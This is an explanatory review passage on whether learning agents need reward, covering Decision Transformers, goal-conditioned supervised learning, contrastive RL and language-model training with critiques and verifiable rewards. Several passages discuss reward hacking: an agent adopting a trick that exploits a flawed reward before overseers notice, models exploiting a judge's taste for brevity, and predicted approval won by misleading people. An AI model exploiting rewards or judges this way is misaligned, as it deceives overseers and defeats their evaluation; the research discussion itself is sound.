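A transformer should have a clearer advantage where the right action depends on something the agent saw earlier. *Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) uses a task of this kind, in which the agent receives a list of instructions, waits, and then has to repeat them in order. An ordinary Decision Transformer cannot do this if the list lies outside its context, so Waide and Lieck added a memory that the network updates while it acts. With ten instructions and a ten-step wait, the modified model made no mistakes when the environment numbered each instruction. When the only cue was a signal to begin, it averaged about −5.7, where a perfect agent scores 0 and guessing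 gives −9. The experiment tests memory rather than the use of reward, because all the training episodes came from a perfect hand-written policy and there were no better or worse episodes for the return label to distinguish.

### Why random recordings sometimes suffice

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay about language models, said the Decision Transformer achieved the best results in offline reinforcement learning despite training on random episodes. Scott Emmons, the first author of *RvS*, replied that this was wrong because the 2021 paper used random data only in a toy example. When he and his colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on random recordings of the walking robots, it scored 3.9, compared with 100.8 when trained on expert data (see the first table above). The essay's author accepted the correction.

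The low score is compatible with the Decision Transformer's success on the Key-to-Door puzzle, where it also learned from random episodes. Roughly 300 of the 10,000 random episodes in that puzzle succeeded by chance, so the network had examples to imitate. Random forces on a robot's joints almost never produce sustained good walking, so the training data has no episodes that match a request for an expert's return.

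Random behaviour succeeds far less often as a task requires more correct choices. If a task requires ten correct choices between two actions, random behaviour succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, so 10,000 episodes contain about ten successes. If it requires 50, random behaviour succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, and even ten times as many episodes would almost certainly contain no successes.

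CQL, a TD method, also did poorly on the random walking data, averaging only 10.1. Most of its lead over the Decision Transformer came from HalfCheetah, where it scored 18.6 against 2.2. A TD method can combine useful moves from different episodes, but only if the data contains them.

Random recordings can be much more useful when the agent is asked to reach a goal that random behaviour often reaches. Emmons and colleagues trained their plain network on random episodes from five tasks, including steering through rooms and opening a door, and asked it to reach various goals. It succeeded 62% of the time on average, compared with 58% for an earlier method that collected new data as it learned. But the whole lead comes from the door task. On the other four tasks, the earlier method averaged 65.5% and the plain network 53.6%, from the same number of steps.

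### Learning from new trials

The Online Decision Transformer trains first on recorded episodes and then on new ones. Waide and Lieck note that it adds a stochastic policy, which chooses actions with some randomness, and a special replay buffer, which stores past episodes for training. The agent acts on a request for a high return, and the trainer stores the new episode with the return it actually earned. The network then trains to predict the actions in the stored episodes. Randomness occasionally produces a better episode, which serves as an example for later requests.

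This kind of exploration stays close to what the agent already does. Suppose a robot's recorded pushes range from 0 to 0.5 and harder pushes bring more reward. The prediction loss trains the network to reproduce the recorded pushes and has no term that favours a push of 0.6, so the agent has to try one by chance before it can learn from it. A value function fitted to the same record would slope upwards at 0.5, and following its gradient would move the policy towards harder pushes immediately.

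Following the value function's gradient is risky offline, because the function may be wrong about actions that are not in the data. Online, the agent can try those actions and correct the estimate. This is a good reason to add a reward-driven term to the loss during online training, even if the agent did well without one offline. An agent trained with that term would no longer be evidence for the weak claim.

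In the recorded Stanford CS25 lecture *Decision Transformer*, Aditya Grover, a co-author of the 2021 paper, described exploration as an unsolved part of the approach. Nothing in the Decision Transformer encourages an agent to seek out unfamiliar situations. Ordinary reinforcement learning often adds a bonus for varied behaviour, but his group's early attempts suggested that these techniques would need changes to work with the Decision Transformer. He thought a loss designed for exploration might reduce the stability that makes supervised learning attractive.

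Grover suggested that an online agent could start with the best return seen so far as its target and raise the target as it improves. He said TD objectives had proved unnecessary offline but might be needed online. With exploration still unsolved, he declined to predict that transformers were the future of reinforcement learning.

### How quickly one exceptional episode changes the agent

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed about what would happen if an agent that continues to learn in this way stumbled on a trick that earned far more reward than anything it had done before. The question matters for safety because the trick might exploit a flaw in the reward, and people would have more time to notice and intervene if the agent adopted it slowly.

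Marks imagined an agent that has 10,000 stored episodes and always aims for a return in the top 5%. Only one of the 500 episodes in that range uses a certain trick. A policy that used the trick every time would predict the other 499 very badly, so training should make the trick only slightly more likely. Gwern replied that a large network learns a model of its environment, and one example might be enough to change its plans. In Gwern's example, returns average 100 until one episode earns 10,000. The network would also raise its estimate of a high return, aim for 10,000, and change its behaviour at once.

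Marks answered that this misdescribes the training. The agent learns to act as it did in past episodes whose returns fell in the requested range, and does not search for the actions most likely to produce such a return. In his version, a program also calculates the range from the stored episodes, so the network's estimates of possible returns do not affect the request.

The training rule supports Marks's argument for the agent he described. If the network fits the store exactly after every episode, the trick's probability after one occurrence is 1/500, or 0.2%. Each repetition adds another example, so the number of examples doubles about every 350 episodes on average, and the trick fills the top 5% after roughly 3,100 episodes. The change is gradual at first, but it would take about three hours in an agent that completes a thousand episodes an hour.

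The answer changes with the way the operator sets the target:

- If the request is for a return of exactly 10,000, the trick is the only matching episode, and an exact fit repeats it immediately.
- If the request is for the single return at the 95th percentile, one exceptional episode barely moves that number. The trick does not match the request, so the agent does not learn to use it.
- Upside-down reinforcement learning draws its requests from between the mean return of the best episodes and one standard deviation above it. If 49 of the best 50 episodes earned 100 and one earned 10,000, the requests would range from about 300 to 1,700. No stored episode earned such a return, so the result would depend on how the network extrapolates.

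Gwern's prediction could therefore come true if the target follows the highest return. It could also come true if the network generalises from the trick to other high requests, because after a few updates a real network may not behave as an exact fit to the training rule would. Marks accepted that the change would happen more easily if the program strongly favoured the highest returns when choosing a target.

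A TD learner responds differently because the size of the reward enters its update. Suppose it values the last action of the trick at 100 and corrects its estimates by a tenth of the error. One reward of 10,000 raises that value to 100 + 0.1 × 9,900 = 1,090. If it values the alternatives at about 100, it will choose this action the next time it reaches the same state. The earlier steps of the trick take longer to learn because the higher value has to spread back to them.

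## Conditioning on goals and demonstrations instead of reward

The return-conditioned agents described so far all needed recorded rewards, so their success could support only the weak claim. Agents that learn from goals or demonstrations can be used to test the middle claim, that an agent can do without reward labels, and the strong claim, that it can do without any evaluative signal.

### Hindsight relabelling

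If an agent misses its goal and ends an episode in cell 1 instead, its moves are still a correct example of how to get to cell 1, whatever its return was. Hindsight relabelling turns such episodes into training data by replacing the goal the agent was pursuing with one it reached.

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, built a complete method on it, called goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL). It repeats four steps:

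1. Draw a goal at random and give it to the agent.
2. Let the agent act for a fixed number of steps.
3. For every pair of moments in the episode, store the earlier state, the action taken there, the later state (as the goal) and the number of steps between them.
4. Train the policy to predict the action from the other three items, using all the episodes stored so far.

In episode B of the corridor record, the robot passed through cells 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These six moments form 15 pairs, so the episode gives 15 examples. One is that going left from cell 2 leads to cell 1 in one step, and another is that it leads to cell 5 in five steps. Episode C had the worst return, but it gives 55 examples, all of them correct about reaching cell 1. An episode of 50 steps, the length Ghosh and colleagues used, gives more than 1,200.

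Including the number of steps in the request affects what the robot learns. When asked to get from cell 2 to cell 5 in three steps, it always goes right, because only the direct route took three steps. Without that number, it sometimes takes the detour, like the earlier robot whose labels gave only the final cell. Ghosh and colleagues count an episode as a success if the agent is at the goal when the episode ends, so a slow route is as good as a fast one. In practice, they left the number of steps out of the input and still saw fairly direct routes.

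An older method, hindsight experience replay (HER), relabels episodes in a similar way, but then recomputes the reward for the new goal and trains a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes GCSL as the same idea without the reward-maximisation step. Comparing HER and GCSL therefore tests whether that step is needed.

Ghosh and colleagues compared GCSL with PPO, a policy gradient method, and a TD method that used HER on five simulated tasks. GCSL ended much closer to the goal than either method when pushing an object with a robot arm and turning one with a robotic hand. It was slightly better at landing a spacecraft and slightly worse than PPO at opening a door. It was also less sensitive than the TD method to network size and update frequency.

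PPO cannot relabel its episodes, so Ghosh and colleagues had to write a reward for it and decide how close to the goal counted as reaching it. GCSL needs no such threshold because the relabelled goal is exactly the state the agent reached. Its training does not compute a reward or maximize expected return, so its results support the middle claim. Its main weakness is exploration, since it relies mostly on the policy's randomness to discover anything new.

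### Why imitating past goal-reaching can fail

Ghosh and colleagues prove a relation between GCSL's training objective and the agent's chance of success:

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

Here J is the probability of reaching the requested goal, and J_GCSL is the total log-probability that the policy assigns to the relabelled actions. T is the number of steps, α is the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data, and C is a constant. The bound loosens quickly as the policy changes. With T = 50 and α = 0.01, the penalty is 4 × 50 × 49 × 0.0001 = 0.98, almost the full range of a probability. Another theorem gives a stronger guarantee, but only when each action has a fixed result and the data policy tries every action.

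Raising a lower bound does not guarantee that success itself rises. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, prove that repeated imitation can make an agent worse in every round. They divide a round into two steps. The averaging step pools the actions that the agent took in state s under all its goals e:

β(a | s) = Σₑ p(e | s) β(a | s, e)

The improvement step then reweights this pooled policy by the value of each action for the requested goal, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

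π(a | s, e) ∝ β(a | s) × Q(s, a, e)

The improvement step is the reweighting that helped the two-action agent earlier. The averaging step can lose more than the improvement step gains, the same fault Štrupl and colleagues found in upside-down reinforcement learning.

An example from Eysenbach and colleagues has three actions and three tasks. Action 3 completes the third task with probability 0.4, and action 1 completes it with probability 0.3. Suppose the agent already has the best policy for every task, each task needs a different action, and all three tasks are equally common. The data pooled across tasks then contain each action equally often. After retraining on these data, the agent chooses action 3 for the third task only 57% of the time (0.4/0.7), and its success rate on that task falls from 0.40 to 0.36. In another of their examples, one round of retraining makes the agent 13% worse.

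The damage is greatest when different goals require different actions in the same states. On a small navigation task, Eysenbach and colleagues requested one goal nine times as often as the other. The agent never learned a near-optimal route to the rarer goal, although they computed every update exactly. Their repair is to clone the pooled behaviour separately, as π_N, and divide by it:

new policy ∝ β(a | s, e) × π(a | s, e) / π_N(a | s)

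On the tasks from the 2019 paper, this improved the median result by only 3%. When they skewed the actions in those tasks, the median improvement was 149%, and when they skewed the goals, it was 62%. They suggest that the original tasks may have been accidentally easy because their data were close to uniform, so GCSL's good results there may not carry over to less balanced problems.

The ratio π/π_N is proportional to Q, so the repair uses a value estimate even though no network learns one explicitly. The repairs for lucky returns also use value estimates. However, the failure of the unrepaired method counts against the view that GCSL is really a form of reward maximisation, because a reward maximiser with exact updates would not keep lowering its success rate.

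GCSL also discards information about failure. If the robot aims for cell 5 and ends in cell 1, GCSL records a success at reaching cell 1 but not the failure to reach cell 5. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* adds this negative feedback. Eysenbach and colleagues found that treating some outcomes as failures for every task helped when data was plentiful and hurt when it was scarce.

### Other properties of an episode as the target

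Relabelling works for any property that a program can compute from an episode. Furuta, Matsuo and Gu (2021), in *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching*, write the property as I(τ), where τ is the rest of the episode, and the requested value as z. The agent should minimise the distance between the two:

minimise the average of D(I(τ), z)

For any recorded episode, setting z = I(τ) makes this distance zero, so the episode is a perfect example of how to meet that request. If I is the sum of the rewards, the method is a Decision Transformer, and if I is the final state, it resembles GCSL. Furuta and colleagues added two versions. The Categorical Decision Transformer matches a histogram, such as one of how often a robot moved at each speed. The Bi-directional Decision Transformer matches a whole sequence of states, which a second transformer processes in reverse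 order and summarises.

In tests on the walking robots, each agent received a held-out episode as its target and was scored on how far the distribution of its forward speeds was from the target's. The average distance was 0.35 for the Categorical version, 0.39 for an ordinary Decision Transformer that received summed speeds instead of rewards, and 1.50 for plain cloning, which ignored the target. The Bi-directional version reached 0.44, although it received neither rewards nor any indication that speed mattered.

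This further supports learning without reward labels, but only if good behaviour means matching a target. Half of the target episodes were the best in the record and half were middling, so an agent could achieve a low distance without walking well. The recordings also came from agents trained with reward.

A separate test used recordings of a simulated cheetah at speeds from 0 to 3, leaving out 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. On requests for the missing speeds, the Categorical version's average distance from the target was 0.14, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary Decision Transformer. How the target is described can therefore matter a great deal when the request is new.

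### Goal-reaching agents that start from nothing

Imitation has done badly on harder goal-reaching tasks, where a different method has made more progress. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained agents that began without demonstrations or an external reward function and had to explore for themselves. Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains a critic that gives a score f to each combination of state, action and possible goal. In training, the critic has to pick out a state that really came later in the same episode from among states that came from other episodes:

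loss = −ln [ e^f(s, a, g) / Σⱼ e^f(s, a, gⱼ) ]

If the true later state g scores 2 and two other states each score 0, the fraction is 7.39/9.39 = 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. A separate policy network learns to choose actions that score high for the requested goal.

Networks for this kind of task usually have two to five layers, but Wang and colleagues trained networks with up to 1,024. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

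| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easier pushing task | 308 | 762 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The scores count how many of 1,000 steps the agent spends at its goal. An agent that needs 300 steps to get there can score at most 700, even if it always arrives. The humanoid's behaviour also changed with depth. With 4 layers it fell over or threw itself towards the goal, with 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault the wall of the U-shaped maze. Deeper networks showed some ability to stitch short trajectories into longer ones. In a maze that spans 6 units, a 64-layer agent trained only on goals at most 3 units from the start sometimes reached the hardest test goal, on the far side of a wall.

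The deep agents outperformed all the other methods on eight of ten tasks. GCSL achieved nothing meaningful on the humanoid tasks or in the big maze, and making its network deeper helped little. The deep agents' gains depended on exploration. When a shallow network collected the data, a deep network learned no more from it than a shallow one did. When training used fixed recordings, 64 layers made performance much worse in two of three environments.

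*A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) applied contrastive reinforcement learning to a robot that received no reward, only a single observation of a block in the left bin as its goal. The robot learned to move its hand, push the block and pick it up before it had ever put the block in the bin. The paper has no clear theoretical explanation for why the robot explored so effectively.

These agents learn without reward labels, but their training still involves maximisation. The simulated tasks define a reward of 1 for being near the goal, which the critic's loss doesn't use. Wang and colleagues define another reward from the goal itself, as (1 − γ) times the probability of reaching it at the next step, where γ is a discount factor. The Q-function for this reward is the discounted probability of being at the goal in the future. An accurate critic ranks actions by this probability, and training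 changes the policy to raise the critic's score.

This is reward-driven learning in the sense used here, with a reward that the algorithm derives from the goal. The middle claim therefore has good support on simpler tasks, where GCSL works, but not on these harder ones. Only agents that maximised a learned value, rather than just imitating, succeeded on the harder tasks.

### Where the evaluation comes from

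One way to find a method's evaluative signal is to ask what an operator would have to change to make the robot avoid the charger instead of reaching it.

| Method | Uses reward labels? | Maximises a learned value? | What the operator would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSL | no | no | the requested goal |
| Bi-directional Decision Transformer | no | no | the target episode |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | no | yes | the requested goal |
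| Cloning of successful episodes | only as a filter | no | the filter |
| Cloning of a skilled driver | no | no | the driver |

In the first three methods, a person specifies which outcome is good, though only during or after training and often with a single image or state. These methods are therefore not evidence for the strong claim.

Episodes can be filtered automatically. Russo mentions robots that collect their own episodes and imitate only the ones a success detector selects. The policy's loss contains no reward, but the detector labels each episode a success or a failure, just as a reward of 1 or 0 would.

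Cloning a skilled driver is the best case for the strong claim. The learner receives no goal, score or label, and its loss would treat a terrible driver's moves the same way. Supporters can fairly say that this learner needs no evaluative signal of its own. Critics can reply that the driver became skilled by finding out which routes worked, and that somebody chose this driver's record. Without that choice, the learner would copy the average driver, which may be good enough where most drivers are competent, though they too became competent by evaluating their own results.

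Both positions are defensible because one concerns the learner's training and the other concerns how the data was produced. Cloning can work without an evaluative signal in training, but this does not show that good behaviour can arise if the process that produced the data also lacked any evaluation. Cloning the unfiltered random episodes of the Key-to-Door puzzle, for example, almost always failed.

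One proposal for safer agents is to use prediction to train a model to answer questions, then have a program ask it which action people will consider best in hindsight. Training would never maximise a measured reward, so the hope is that the agent would have no incentive to tamper with the measurement.

People would still supply the evaluation, through their judgements of past actions and the values they state in the question. They would also supply it when the agent learns from experience, because a human reviewer and a jury of earlier models would filter the new training examples. One known gap is that a prediction that people will consider an action best can be correct because the action would mislead them into approving of it. The proposed remedy is to add more training examples in which the honest action is the right answer. No experiment has yet tested the plan, which depends on solving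 open problems in continual learning.

### Whether a goal is a reward under another name

Critics of the middle claim can argue that a goal is just another way of describing a reward. Ghosh and colleagues themselves express the goal as a reward r_g(s), which is 1 if s = g and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward at the end of the episode equals the probability of reaching the goal.

The general version of this argument is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. "Reward is enough", by Silver and colleagues, extends this from goals to intelligence. The humanoid that learned to walk and vault a wall gives this some support, because nobody specified either skill and both came from maximising one simple objective.

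A serious difficulty for both ideas is that it is too easy to find a reward that fits an agent's behaviour. If the reward is 1 for each action a fixed policy would choose and 0 for every other action, the policy maximises it, even if all it does is bump against a wall. Showing that some reward fits therefore reveals little about the agent. The claim that a simple reward will lead a learner to intelligence is much more substantial, but only experiments can test it.

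Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out conditions under which a reward can represent somebody's preferences about what an agent does. Four are standard in decision theory. The preferences must cover every pair of options, contain no cycles, have no sudden jumps as probabilities change, and stay the same when both options are mixed with the same third one. The remaining condition concerns time. Let u be the value of a course of events, and let the same first step t come before two possible futures, A and B. Then

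u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The first step may scale the difference between the futures by a discount factor γ(t), but it may not reverse their order. Rearranging the equation shows that u(t, then A) − γ(t) u(A) is the same number for every future A. If we call this number r(t), then

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

This is the usual sum of discounted rewards. The conditions therefore imply that a reward exists, and the hypothesis is only as general as those conditions.

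Some reasonable goals violate these conditions. Furuta and colleagues asked their simulated cheetah to run forward and do backflips within the same episode. An operator who wants equal amounts of each will prefer backflips after running and running after backflips. Because this preference depends on past behaviour, no reward based only on the current step can represent the goal. A designer can fix this by adding a record of past behaviour to the state. Another operator might want two chargers to get equal use, and so prefer a coin toss between them to choosing either one for certain. The expected return of the coin toss is the average of the two chargers' expected returns, so it can't be higher than both.

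In *Reward is not Necessary* (2022), Thomas Ringstrom argues that agents do not need reward. His agent plans to increase its empowerment, a measure of its capacity to bring about many different futures. A robot with a flat battery can go nowhere, so increasing empowerment would lead it to recharge even if nobody had attached a reward to charging. However, empowerment is also a number that the agent maximises, and it is higher for a charged robot than for a flat one. Ringstrom's agent may do without an external reward, but it still has an evaluative signal that its designer chose.

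Much of this dispute comes from confusing whether a reward can describe an agent's behaviour with whether the agent was trained by reward. Suppose a TD learner and a clone of a skilled driver both go straight to the charger. The same reward describes them equally well. If the operator reverses the sign of the reward and lets both continue training, the TD learner will change course, but the clone will keep going to the charger until it gets a different driver to copy.

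GCSL separates the two questions in the same way. The reward r_g describes exactly what the operator wants, but retraining lowered its expected value from 0.40 to 0.36 in the three-task example.

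## What language models show

A network trained to copy a skilled driver can learn without a reward or a goal, but only from a record that somebody chose. Large language models, the networks behind AI chatbots, begin the same way on a far larger scale. In pretraining, a transformer learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, most of it written by people. The loss is −ln P(next token). The Decision Transformer uses the same loss when it chooses among separate actions, but its input includes a return label, which pretraining does not use.

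A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers usually then train it with reward. Language models can therefore show both what a model can learn from prediction alone and what reward adds.

### Learning everything and asking for the best

Eric Jang's essay *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) proposes training a network on both good and bad behaviour, then asking it for the best. His argument starts from the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs. If a trainer knew the best action in every situation, a network could copy it. A policy gradient method has to find that action by running episodes, and it needs many of them just to measure the network's performance. For a robot that succeeds about half the time, measuring the success rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 trials. A general-purpose robot would face millions of tasks, and its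 trainer would need new estimates after every update.

Offline TD methods need no new trials, but Jang expects the deadly triad to become a worse problem as networks and tasks grow. He reports that colleagues tried CQL and another offline method on large robotics problems and found them harder to get working than behaviour cloning. He suggests using supervised learning instead, with a description of each episode's outcome as an input. The operator could then specify an outcome that no recorded episode had.

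One of Jang's main examples is the Decision Transformer, which uses the return as the description. He also cites AlphaStar, an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its developers found that imitating all human players, with each player's skill as an input, worked better than imitating only the experts' strategies. Jang prefers descriptions in ordinary language because they can cover the task and the style of behaviour as well as its quality.

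The weakest step in Jang's proposal is asking a model for something absent from its training data. Jang's evidence is an image model that drew a banana performing stand-up comedy, although its training data probably contained no such picture. The model had seen bananas and comedians separately and could combine them. The walking robots trained on random data had no such parts to combine, and asking them for an expert's return achieved almost nothing. The proposal is more plausible for language, where a new request is usually a new combination of familiar elements.

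The 2022 essay that Emmons corrected on random episodes makes a similar case for language models. In its account, a network trained only to predict is a simulator, distinct from the characters whose words it generates. The same model can continue a smuggler's plan or a report by the committee investigating him. When it predicts a person with a goal, it produces behaviour that serves that goal, although pretraining favours no particular goal. The model's predictions also do not affect the text it sees in pretraining, so the loss gives it no incentive to make that text easier to predict.

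Pretraining makes a model's text realistic but not necessarily correct. A base model may follow a question with a common mistake or with another question, because people often write both. Users of early models sometimes got better answers by telling the model to play a very clever version of itself, a prompt that works like a target return.

### Return labels in dialogue

*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested return conditioning on language models. A small model with 82 million parameters first learned to predict what human agents said to customers, then generated its own replies. A reply scored 1 if an automatic measure found its meaning close enough to the human agent's reply, and 0 otherwise. The Decision Transformer version used this score as the return label, with a target of 1.

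The table gives the percentage of replies that earned the reward. PPO is the policy gradient method from the goal-reaching experiments.

| Conversations | Prediction only | Copying the successes | Decision Transformer | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail support | 27.6 | 30.7 | 32.1 | 27.4 |
| Travel and bookings | 13.0 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 14.7 |
| Cinema tickets | 44.6 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 45.2 |

In a separate run for the comparison with PPO, the Decision Transformer scored 31.4, 17.6 and 46.5. The paper says PPO did better than prediction alone, but on retail support PPO's reward was slightly lower. PPO's best setting there, which penalized departures from the original model more strongly, reached 27.9. This is still well below the Decision Transformer's score, so the conclusion holds for these small models.

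Human raters, who scored 100 examples from 1 to 3 for similarity to the human reply, agreed with the automatic measure. The average score was 1.98 for prediction only, 2.27 for copying the successes and 2.36 for the Decision Transformer. Using the label as an input instead of a filter again made only a modest difference. On retail support, the gap was 1.8 percentage points with a fifth of the data and 1.4 with four fifths, and it shrank to 0.3 in a model about four times as large.

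A language model writing a single reply avoids two of the problems described earlier. Adding a token to a sentence always gives the same longer sentence, so a reply cannot succeed through a lucky response from the environment. Each partial reply also arises from only one sequence of tokens, so two recorded replies never reach the same state by different routes, and Q-learning has nothing to stitch together. Sodhi and colleagues therefore expected the two approaches to be comparable. The argument applies only to single replies, because the customer's answers in a longer conversation reintroduce chance.

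A value estimate was still useful for choosing among finished replies. When each method ranked replies from the original model, a Q-learning method picked a successful one 28.5% of the time on retail support, compared with 25.7% for the Decision Transformer. On cinema tickets the two were almost equal.

### Preference labels and written feedback

Labels can also be used during pretraining, as in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023). In the conditional version of this approach, each passage of training text is marked as acceptable or unacceptable. The model learns to predict both kinds, and the operator then asks for the acceptable kind.

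*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) compares models given these marks throughout pretraining to models given them only near the end. On prompts designed to provoke bad responses, the models with marks throughout always did better than those with marks on only the last 330 million tokens, and tended to do better than those with marks on only the last 1.6 billion. Both groups learned by conditioning, so the comparison shows the benefit of starting early but does not test conditioning against reward.

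A label can also be a written critique. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, object that a single number loses information. The critiques "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become a reward of 0.8. They train a feedback-conditional policy, which predicts an answer o from a question x and the critique c that the answer received. With unlimited data and an exact fit, it learns

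π(o | x, c) ∝ π₀(o | x) × P(c | x, o)

where π₀ is the original model and P(c | x, o) is the chance that the answer gets that critique. This is the reweighting formula from the earlier section with a critique in place of a return. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the critic praises 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. A request for praise then gives a correct answer with probability 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.82.

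Their experiment used a base model with about 7 billion parameters, and had four stages:

1. The base model wrote eight answers to each question. The researchers dropped questions it had always or never answered correctly, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each of the others.
2. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote a critique of each answer and gave it a score.
3. The base model trained to predict the answers from the questions and critiques.
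4. The trained model wrote new answers in response to requests for a positive critique. It then trained on these answers with the critiques they actually received.

The main reward-driven baseline was GRPO, a policy gradient method explained below. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five maths tests and three general reasoning tests.

| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
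| None beyond pretraining | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Copying correct answers | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback conditioning, recorded answers only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Copying correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback conditioning, then new answers | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Feedback conditioning with new answers matched the best reward-driven result on both sets of tests, since differences of 0.3 points are too small to put either approach ahead. The maths score depended on the settings, and fell to 35.3 with one update for each batch of new answers instead of four.

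GRPO also trained on GPT-5-nano's scores here, although a program could have checked the answers to maths problems directly. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison between a judge's written feedback and its scores, but it does not test conditioning against the strongest form of reward-driven training.

The critique strongly affected the model's answers. On one maths test, the model from the third stage scored 68.5% when asked for an answer that would earn full praise and 17.1% when asked for one that a critic would call incoherent. The base model scored 63.8%. The model had learned to answer badly on request, just as a Decision Transformer learns to earn a low return.

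Luo and colleagues write that the method works without verifiers, conversion to numbers or data filtering, but their experiment used all three to some extent. They chose the questions and answers for the first round of training based on whether the answers were correct, and they used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which critiques counted as positive. The scores may be unnecessary, since an operator could write the positive critique by hand, but the reported results were obtained with them.

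They also prove that the policy conditioned on praise exactly solves a reward maximisation problem, where the reward is ln P(praise | x, o) and there is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Russo's theorem implies the same for imitating successes. Training fits the model to praised and criticised answers alike, and conditioning on praise when the model is in use selects the policy that solves the maximisation problem.

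Models trained on words instead of rewards can still learn to exploit a judge's tastes. When the positive critiques praised brevity, the answers became shorter in each round and training became unstable, so the researchers removed critiques that mentioned length. However, GPT-5-nano gave the model's answers lower scores than GRPO's at similar accuracy, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that their method exploits the judge's tastes less. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on critiques may also follow incorrect ones.

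Several methods from 2026 combine written feedback with reward:

- In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a judge gives each draft a reward and a critique, and the model uses the critique to write a better version. GRPO then trains the model on both.
- *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains the model to predict the critique as an addition to the usual reward objective. In Luo and colleagues' tests, a method based on learning to write critiques, with no reward objective, reduced the maths average to 9.1%.
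- *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) treats feedback as information about whether an answer achieved its goal, whereas a feedback-conditional policy treats the feedback itself as the goal.

These designs suggest that critiques and rewards are useful together. They do not show that conditioning on critiques fails without a reward.

### Rewards for checkable answers

The strongest case for reward comes from problems with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer and returns a pass or a fail as the reward. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second network that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls verifiable rewards the dominant paradigm for the later training of reasoning models, which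 write out long chains of working before they answer. That claim describes the field as a whole and doesn't establish how any particular commercial model learned.

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), it received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its output in the required format, but none for its intermediate reasoning. The model still developed behaviors such as checking its own results, and did better on complex problems than models that had only learned from worked examples. Some researchers apply this training directly to a pretrained base model, with no worked examples in between, as DeepSeek did with a version called R1-Zero.

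GRPO, the usual algorithm, generates a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer in a group of four is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct answer's tokens more probable and the wrong answers' tokens less probable. This is reward-driven learning in the sense used here, although the group average replaces a learned value function.

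R1 may outperform models that imitated worked examples partly because GRPO also trains it on its own new answers, so its lead does not isolate the effect of maximising reward. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that using new answers matters a great deal. In maths, feedback conditioning scored 28.8% with recorded answers and 38.7% with new ones, while GRPO, which also used new answers, scored 38.4%. They conclude that the essence of reinforcement learning is interaction with an environment and that scalar reward is optional. Their experiment is small, but it fits the finding from simulated robots that the data often matters more than the choice of algorithm.

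Reward-driven training lets a model find its own way to an answer, which is both an advantage and a safety concern. If only the final answer is checked, the model can use any method that passes, including ones the developer would not want. Imitation ties the model more closely to the recorded methods, and with an explicit label, the operator can define what kind of behaviour the label should stand for. How much freedom the model has depends on the whole training procedure, so a model with a little reward-driven training may still stay close to the text it learned from.

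### Whether reward adds abilities or brings them out

Some researchers argue that reward-driven training mainly makes a model more likely to use abilities it already has. They test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The main evidence is the Limit-of-RLVR study by Yue and colleagues (2025). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises the study as finding that standard training with verifiable rewards often raises pass@1, but does not raise pass@k for large k and sometimes lowers it.

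| Model | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But given 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

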